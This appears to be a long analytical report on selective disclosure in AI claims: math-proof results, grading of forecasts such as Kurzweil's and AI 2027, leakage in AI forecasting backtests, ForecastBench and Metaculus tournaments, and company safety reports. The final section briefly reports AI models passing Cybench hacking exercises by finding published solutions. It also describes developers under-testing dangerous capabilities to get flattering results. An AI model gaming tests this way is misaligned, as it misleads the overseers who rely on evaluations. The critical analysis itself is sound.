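| Accounts of the model's reasoning | All ten results | Ten results |

The number of failures affects how far readers should trust the results that had no Lean proof. Suppose the model fails on 3,600 problems but writes a proof for each anyway, and one bad proof in a hundred gets past the people who select results for publication. They would publish 36 false results along with the true ones, compared with about one if the model had failed on only 100 problems. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs, and each one removes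 this risk for the result it covers.

A developer can try the same problem many times, so the number of attempts can exceed the number of problems. The two numbers are probably close for most of the October results. Dent (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. At least one result did not come from the standard procedure. It concerned the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more computing than the others.

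OpenAI also disclosed that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Like the $2,000 figure from August, this average covers only the successes. If the failed attempts used as much computing on average, the total was equivalent to about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or 32 hours for each of the 372 results.

The success rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues point out that 9.3% is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rate may have been lower because the problems were much harder, not because the model was worse. A developer could raise its success rate by leaving out problems it expected the model to fail. Readers also have to rely on OpenAI for the total of 4,000, because it ran the tests itself on a model that nobody else could use.

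### A list fixed in advance

A benchmark can have both computer-checked proofs and a known total of problems attempted if someone other than the developer chooses the problems beforehand. Adamczewski and Bloom did this with conjectures by Paul Erdős in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They were responding partly to a 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not".

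Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still open on a website that tracks them, for their mathematical interest and difficulty. To score a point, an AI system had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, without human help and on a budget of $300 per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems and reported a result for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

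This result is compatible with the 9.3% that OpenAI reported in October for a different model and a different set of problems. Bloom deliberately chose difficult problems for the list, which also excluded any that AI had solved by August because they were no longer open. Two successes are also too few for a precise estimate. If we treat the 68 as a random sample of similar problems, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%.

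## Forecasts of AI progress and who grades them

Most forecasts about technology need a human judge, unlike a proof of an Erdős conjecture, which a computer can check. The judge is often the forecaster, whose verdicts can differ sharply from an outsider's on the same predictions.

### Ray Kurzweil's 86%

In the late 1990s, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019 and later decades in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the 147 predictions he counted for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. The first two groups made up 86% of the total, a figure he was still quoting in an interview with Fortune (2017).

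Kurzweil listed the predictions one by one, including his failures, and gave a verdict and reasons for each, so readers can see how generous he was. He marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", citing iPods worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He marked as essentially correct his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by counting a desk printer, and he expected chips with several cores to supply the rest.

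Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions for 2009 from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group of volunteers, on the website Youtopia, graded more harshly. In 2020, 34 volunteers used the same scale to grade 105 of the book's predictions about 2019.

| Year predicted | Predictions | Judges | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
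|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 147 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | 172 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | 172 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 105 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% |

The volunteers may have made mistakes too. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that some volunteers might not have known which products were already on sale, and that Kurzweil might have thought new products were more widespread than they were. One reader proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's reasons and seeing how many changed their minds, which would help separate ignorance from real disagreement.

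The number of predictions also depends on who is counting. Kurzweil had earlier counted only 108 for 2009, of which he judged 89 correct and 13 essentially correct, a combined 94%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can also change the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives one success out of two, although the success was only a prediction that most local roads would stay as they were.

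A few of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were hardly predictions. One was that people would by then fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, which anatomists had long known. The accuracy of others depended on the exact date. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote, which was false in 2019 but seemed to come true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", because even 30% was much better than chance. But nobody had calculated how many predictions on such a mixed list would come true by chance. A better comparison would be with other people's forecasts from the same time. One of Armstrong's readers offered to look for a copy of the book in which, as a high-school student, they had marked the predictions that seemed right.

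Critics can disclose selectively too. Kurzweil fairly complained that one of his critics had listed three of his 147 predictions as accurate and five as false, and had ignored nearly all the rest.

### Nearly right, or merely early

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from political experts and then asking them about the results. Experts whose forecasts had failed often said that the event had nearly happened, that it would still happen later, or that something unforeseeable had prevented it. Any of these explanations can be true, but forecasters seldom apply the same reasoning to their successes by admitting that a correct forecast nearly failed.

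Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category is mostly for predictions that he considered a few years early. He defends it with the example of his 2002 bet of $20,000 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. A computer passes if it converses so well that judges take it for a human. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would win if a computer failed in 2029 and passed in 2033, but argues that his own view of the future would still have been the correct one, since Kapor thinks the test will take centuries to pass, if it ever happens.

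This is reasonable up to a point, since an error of four years is small in a forecast made decades ahead. But Kurzweil decided how much delay to allow after he knew the results. Many technologies also stay in use once they arrive, so almost any prediction that something will be invented will count as correct if the allowance is long enough. A forecaster who wants credit for being close should say beforehand how late a predicted event can happen and still count.

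Forecasters can also word a prediction so vaguely that it can't be proved wrong. A statement that AI "could" or "may" replace most programmers by 2030 fits both outcomes. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner give an example of the confusion this causes. In 1951 US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who led the team, had meant odds of about 65%. His colleagues had all agreed on the wording, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

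Sceptics of AI can be vague too. Lunt published the forecasts in *My AI Predictions for 2027* because being right wouldn't count unless they were on the record. But one of them is that language models will be "still very stupid", which Lunt could defend almost regardless of what the models can do.

Sometimes an outsider makes a forecast precise. Anthropic had loosely predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed a definition specific enough for the prediction to be proved wrong, and gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic could still say it meant something else, so it is better if forecasters define their terms themselves.

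A testable version of the earlier forecast that AI will disrupt medicine in the coming years might be "There is a 70% probability that the FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices will have at least 2,500 entries on 31 December 2028." This has a date, a measure, a public source and a probability. The forecaster should also say how to grade the forecast if the FDA stops updating the list. This version is narrower than the original, since 2,500 approved devices might change medicine very little. Someone who means "disrupt" would need several such questions, perhaps including some about doctors' jobs and patients' survival.

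### AI 2027 and its graders

In April 2025 five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI surpasses human abilities within a few years. They complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible.

They also cited their earlier forecasting successes. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", which is a co-author's overall impression, without a count of hits and misses. The group graded the new scenario much more carefully.

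Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast each of the scenario's numbers had moved compared with the forecast. A number on schedule scored 1, and one moving at half the predicted speed scored 0.5. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026. In July they added that newer data suggested 75%. These are some of the individual results:

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
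|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, considers less informative than measures of what AI can do. It therefore averaged within each category first, and got 58% to 66%. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group published all these figures and put one of the lower ones in its headline, so readers have little reason to suspect that it chose the method to improve its score. It could have removed any doubt by announcing the method in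 April 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded one measure against two versions of the prediction. The measure is the length of coding tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete with 80% reliability, as estimated by the research organisation METR. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph published with the scenario. But that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying forecasting model that reached the scenario's dates. The first grade is fairer for the published forecast, because readers saw that graph, while the second may better show whether the forecasting model works.

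Progress on "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, was 17% of the predicted pace. This matters more than a late valuation because the scenario's later events depend on AI accelerating its own development. The graders attributed the low figure mostly to a revised starting point, since they now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed at the time.

The group also judged that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on pace, but these were easier to satisfy. It admitted that one of them, that companies would write down rules for their models' behaviour, was already true when the scenario came out. Another was that AI systems in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The scenario had excluded incidents that users provoked, and the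 group couldn't decide how far this one counted, because users had provoked only part of it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading objected that nobody had defined "frequently" in a passage about companies updating their models. The reader had taken it to mean daily or weekly and gave the prediction a B.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, called the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and only about a month behind. The scenario had been out for only about five months at the end of August. If those five months of predicted progress took six, progress was at about 83% of the predicted pace, which is closer to 65% than "a month behind" suggests. The review also noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

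The same forecasters have changed their dates several times, always in public. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a contributor to the original work, reports that their estimates moved later during 2025 and earlier again at the start of 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding (the date by which he thought it as likely as not) had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

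In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speedup of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. This doesn't contradict the February grade, which covered 2025 and averaged many measures. But someone could now accurately quote "five months ahead" to praise the scenario or "65% of the pace" to attack it.

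The title of *AI 2027* can be graded in two ways. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians were somewhat later. If AGI arrives in 2029, critics will say the title was wrong, and the group can correctly reply that it had thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. A probability for each year lets readers grade the forecast without arguing about the title.

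### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% can't be simply right or wrong, so forecasters often use the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the FDA's list reaches 2,500 entries in time, the 70% forecast above scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If not, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. (Some publications add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

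The formula rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but announces p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Forecasters can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when p equals q, so they get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21. Saying 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, and saying 100% raises it to 0.30.

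Squaring the error is essential because it removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the score were just the distance between the probability and the outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 by saying 70% and a better score, 0.30, by saying 100%.

However, the term q(1 − q) depends on how uncertain the event is. An honest, well-informed forecaster expects to score about 0.05 on questions where the correct probability is 95%, and 0.24 on questions where it is 60%. A forecaster can therefore get an excellent average by predicting only near-certain events, such as large AI companies releasing new models next year.

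Leaving out failures also improves a forecaster's Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance and seven of them happen. The average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. If the forecaster deletes the three failures, the average falls to 0.09. The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report their true probabilities, but not to disclose all their forecasts.

### The same questions for everyone

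Organisers can prevent much of this by choosing the questions themselves. Epoch AI analysed a survey by AI Digest in which many people answered the same questions about AI progress in 2025, so an easy question gave nobody an advantage. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Respondents also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Someone who saw only the SWE-bench result would think that respondents had been too optimistic about AI in general, and someone who saw only the revenue result would think the opposite.

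A fixed list of questions works best if participants must answer all of them. If they can skip questions, organisers can replace each missing answer with the group's average, so that skipping a hard question gives no advantage over other participants.

Comparing forecasters can also show whether their skill carries over from one subject to another. Todd (2026) compared several groups over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd found that his own forecasts were better than most but also underestimated progress. He graded his own forecasts alongside his rivals’, so an independent judge would make the comparison more convincing.

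A forecaster working alone can at least publish every prediction and its result. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next year, which the following report grades. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Full credit for partial hits would raise the rate to 67%, and choosing easier predictions could raise it further, so a rate much lower than Kurzweil's 86% doesn't mean the report's forecasters are less skilled. Adding probabilities would make the predictions more informative, because readers can't tell whether the forecasters had thought a missed prediction was certain or unlikely.

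The forecasting website Metaculus keeps this kind of record for many people. It publishes each question with the rules for settling it and stores the history of users' forecasts. Its peer score compares a user with others on the same question and averages the result over time, so a user who says 20% for a year and switches to 95% the day before the answer is known gains very little. Scoring the changing AI 2027 dates this way would count each date for as long as the forecaster held it, so nobody could claim credit for only the best one. Users can still choose which questions to answer, but they gain little from easy ones because other users get them right too. Forecasters who need secrecy can seal their answers, provided the questions are public.

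Public bets discourage vague forecasts because the two sides have to agree on what would count as winning. Kurzweil and Kapor, for example, negotiated elaborate rules for the Turing test in their bet. Forecasters also gain nothing by betting on both sides, whereas they can publish two incompatible forecasts and delete the one that fails. But a bet at even odds shows only that one person thinks the event more likely than not and the other thinks it less likely than not. Bettors also choose their opponents. The economist Bryan Caplan built a perfect betting record largely by betting against other people's extreme predictions, which takes good judgement but is little evidence of how well he would do on a fixed list of hard questions.

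### Too few answers

Even a complete record may contain too few forecasts to show how accurate a forecaster is. If the 69 graded forecasts in the State of AI Report were independent, its 48% success rate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Most people who forecast AI progress have far fewer settled predictions, and their most important ones, about AI that surpasses humans, are still open.

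AI forecasts also tend to succeed or fail together. A reader of Armstrong's results observed that someone could turn a single belief about faster chips into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software. If N forecasts all have the same correlation r with one another, they are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 15 numbers in the AI 2027 grading would be worth about two. The real correlation is unknown, but a shortage of chips or one large breakthrough could move most of them in the same direction. Adding more questions about the same trend therefore helps much less than adding questions about something else, such as laws or public opinion.

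Finally, the organisers' own figures can be wrong. The AI Digest survey told participants that AI companies' revenue had been about $4.5 billion in 2024, and later settled the 2025 figure at about $30.5 billion, nearly seven times as much. One participant, who had predicted about $17 billion, later heard that the 2024 figure was closer to $6.4 billion. If so, revenue grew less than fivefold, and participants who applied a sensible growth rate to the survey's figure lost points for the organisers' mistake. Question writers can't prevent every such error, but they can name the source in advance, say which figure counts if it is later revised, and let someone who made no forecast settle disputes.

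## AI forecasting systems in backtests and live tournaments

Some developers say their AI systems forecast as well as the best people. The quickest way to check is a backtest, in which a system forecasts events whose outcomes the testers already know, using only information from before the events. Some backtests have produced badly inflated scores, so a claim to match human forecasters is much easier to believe if the system made its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

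### FiveThirtyNine and its 177 questions

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bot searched for news articles, weighed reasons for and against an event, and gave a probability. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, tested it on 177 settled questions from Metaculus. The bot was 87.7% accurate, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd was 87.0% accurate. They called the bot superhuman because crowds, they reasoned, forecast better than nearly any individual.

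The bot's original Brier score was 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by Metaculus and others. The score improved to 0.0934 only after Platt scaling, a statistical correction that makes a forecaster's probabilities more or less extreme. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch asks whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same correction. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and acknowledges that a simple bot this good would make much of its work obsolete.

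Phan and colleagues had limited the bot to articles from before a cut-off date, but the limit was unreliable. One of their questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A reader commenting on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the LessWrong version of the announcement, searched Google for the subject with a cut-off of 1 October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from 19 April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code looked for tags showing when a page last changed, though such tags may be wrong. The search showed how answers could leak, but not how many of the 177 forecasts this affected.

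The researcher Danny Halawi found another leak. GPT-4o could state that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of a question in the Metaculus data. Phan and colleagues had assumed that the model's training data ended that month, before the events in the test.

Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the bot was only about halfway between answering 50% every time (0.25) and matching the crowd. This was an informal backtest, but leaked answers would have helped the bot, so they can't explain its poor score.

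FiveThirtyNine is now mainly of historical interest, because current systems use much stronger models.

### Four faults in backtests

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that date-limited searches often leak later information. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, among pages dated January–September 2024. One page, supposedly from January, highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October. Old pages can leak information even if nobody has edited them, because search engines rank them using later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

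Training data can also include material from after a developer's stated cut-off. One version of GPT-4o, with an official cut-off of October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When a prompt from Paleka and colleagues stated that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date. The date may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. Testers can avoid this uncertainty by using only events from after the model's release, but they then have fewer questions.

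The choice of questions can give away answers too. Whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 was a reasonable question in 2021, but a backtest run in 2025 could include it only if the answer was no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set and at least 10% in another. Questions written afterwards from news reports can also give away answers by being oddly specific. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask beforehand.

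Finally, a developer can try many settings and report the best, as with private variants on Chatbot Arena. Forecasting is especially vulnerable because one event can determine the answers to many questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about 2025 that depend on the 2024 US election. Suppose there are 100 events, each with a 90% chance of happening if the Republicans won and a 10% chance if the Democrats did. A forecaster who considered the election a toss-up should answer 50% to every question, for a Brier score of 0.25. A developer could instead test one version that always says 90% and another that always says 10%. Each has an expected score of 0.41, which is much worse. But whichever party wins, one version will score about 0.09, and the developer can publish that one.

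Metaculus found that a GPT-4.1 prompt produced by an automated search beat the standard prompt in development but did worse in live use. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it averaged 2.76 points a question in the live autumn 2025 tournament, while the standard prompt averaged 4.71. Luck in the selection may not be the only reason, because the search rewarded prompts for agreeing with the human crowd rather than for being right.

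### ForecastBench and its 2024 human baseline

In a live test, developers submit forecasts to an outside operator before the outcomes are known, and the operator scores everyone on the same questions. A search can't reveal an outcome that hasn't happened, and the developer can't choose the questions or backdate an answer.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and half are generated from data such as share prices. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds write in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that teams have 24 hours to answer and may use any method. The institute publishes the teams' forecasts a day later, and a system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days.

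In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. The institute had earlier forecast overall parity for November 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

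The human baseline is the weak point in ForecastBench's comparison. The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and the newest systems have answered none of the same questions, so ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market's price from the forecaster's, which measures how each side did relative to the market. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that the human forecasts are two years old and calls for a proper competition. Hatch was writing for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

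Entrants also see a market price from ten days before the deadline, so they can score well by copying it. ForecastBench's index runs from 0 to 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates that copying the price would have scored about 70.9 on market questions in August, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. ForecastBench's own basic models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is lower than they would have scored by copying it.

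Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. 442 entries were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market. Dominus argues that neither needs the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi because of its high score, which may partly reflect luck.

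### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus uses fresh human forecasts in its FutureEval tournaments. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and ten professionals with excellent records answered 99 of them. Bots had 90 minutes to answer each question, while the professionals had three days and could confer. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them.

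The main comparison is between two teams, each of which pools its members' forecasts. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that Metaculus picked the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions the professionals did not answer. A bot that got onto the team by luck therefore brought no inflated score into the comparison. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

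using the probabilities the teams gave to what actually happened. If the professionals said 80%, the bots said 70% and the event happened, the bots would score about −13.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

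*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports the newest result. The professionals' lead over the bots was tiny and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

A lead that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. In the spring, the margin of error allowed for a range from a bot deficit of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. But even the larger deficit is small compared with the 20-point deficit of 2025, so the improvement is real. Some earlier claims of equality used a much looser standard. FutureSearch criticised a 2024 paper that treated Brier scores as equivalent if they differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd in that study scored 0.19, so answering 50% to every question would have counted as equal to it.

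Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which they compete with a wider group of people. An AI won it for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) cites the Cup and ForecastBench to support its claim that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. The Metaculus team results support the claim that AI equals top human performance, but not that it exceeds it. Alexander adds that researchers still need to find out how well AI handles less traditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

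### Skipped questions and extra entries

Rankings can depend on how the organisers treat missing answers. ForecastBench counts each one as a forecast of 50% and lists only entries that answered at least 95% of the questions, according to Dominus. A skipped question therefore scores 0.25, while market prices score about 0.08 on average. If a forecaster as good as the market skipped 5% of typical market questions, its average score would worsen by about 0.009. That is almost twice the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters on those questions, so a brief technical fault could change which of the two ranks higher.

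Metaculus ranks bots by their total peer scores, so skipping a question counts the same as giving an average answer, which hurts good bots and helps bad ones. In the spring tournament, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut both averaged about 18.3 points a question. Atlas answered 290 questions and came second, while Chestnut answered 228 and came fifth. Ranking by average would have put Chestnut second, but it would also have rewarded luck on a few questions. One bot with a top-five average answered only 51 questions and finished 41st on total points.

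Both Preseen bots apparently came from the forecasting company of that name, and the company Torchcast held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July. Entering several systems gives a developer more chances to be lucky. The average scores of the spring tournament's top ten bots had 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. If a developer entered five equally good bots and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would score about 2.5 points too high on average. The top ten averages ranged only from 13.2 to 18.9, so a difference of 2.5 points could move a bot up several places. The true effect is probably smaller, because bots that answer the same questions tend to be lucky together.

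These extra entries are less of a problem than private variants on Chatbot Arena, because the weaker ones stay on the leaderboard and readers can count them. But ForecastBench accepts anonymous entries, and one ranked above the superforecasters on market questions in July. A developer could enter several systems anonymously and later claim only the best. The institute gives each team its own upload folder, so it could publish the number of entries per team without revealing names.

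### Advertising only the wins

A company can also advertise truthfully but selectively by mentioning only the tournament in which it ranked highest. Cassi AI ranked first among the AI systems on ForecastBench in July. A bot called cassi, presumably from the same company, came sixth among the bots in Metaculus's spring tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard that shows it in fourth place in the Summer Cup on 20 August.

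Developers can choose from many contests. Metaculus runs its main tournament every four months and a smaller one, MiniBench, every two weeks (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). A bot with a 5% chance of winning each MiniBench would have a 74% chance of winning at least one of the 26 held in a year.

Even a single benchmark can give people several results to choose from. ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard covers only questions generated from data, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on it in July. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had criticized people for citing this leaderboard as evidence that AI had matched superforecasters. At the time, superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, which the leaderboard excludes.

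A developer could avoid suspicion of selective disclosure by announcing which tournaments it will enter and later listing every result. It should also identify the version it entered each time. Metaculus lets developers update their bots during a tournament, so a bot's final score may reflect several versions, and customers may get a version that did not compete.

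## Company safety reports and outside review

In a forecasting tournament, an outside operator sets the questions and scores every entrant. But the company that built an AI model usually runs the model's safety tests, writes up the results and decides what the public will see.

Companies publish these results in two main forms. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the company's tests of the model and their results. A risk report covers several months and presents the company's argument about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. It ran to 186 pages and covered February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

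### Choices that stay with the developer

The company chooses the evidence for its own safety report. A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it, and by August this had happened to Anthropic's best tests of whether its models could do AI research. Other kinds of evidence can be weak. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and found that the survey revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed it (METR, 2026). METR also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

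The company also chooses which version of a model to test and how hard to try. A low score is reassuring on a test of dangerous abilities, so the company can get a flattering result by making too little effort. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. Ten attempts have an 18% chance of including a success (1 − 0.98^10), while 200 attempts have a 98% chance. A company that stops after ten will probably be able to report truthfully that it never saw the model succeed.

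Kouremetis (2026) points out in *Every Model Cheats* that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, without an audit for cheating. Models sometimes pass such exercises by finding published solutions online, so a pass rate alone doesn't show how many exercises a model solved on its own.

Outside evaluators can ask about some of these choices. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it sent the company an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, but METR still had to trust those answers.

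Timing is the least visible of a company's disclosure choices. Employees may use a model for months before the company releases it, and some models are never released. Readers who wait for system cards won't know what these unreleased models can do, even though employees may already be using them to build their successors.

### The missing number in the August report

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, companies and governments will have less time to prepare for each new model. Anthropic therefore reports how large the speedup is. In its public August report, the company said AI had sped up this research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

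METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of the company's indicators. It thought the public would have learned more if Anthropic had described this as roughly two.

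The public statement may have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true of a speedup of 1.2, which is close to what some well-informed outsiders expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The understatement mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.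 It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

### What METR was allowed to see and publish

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

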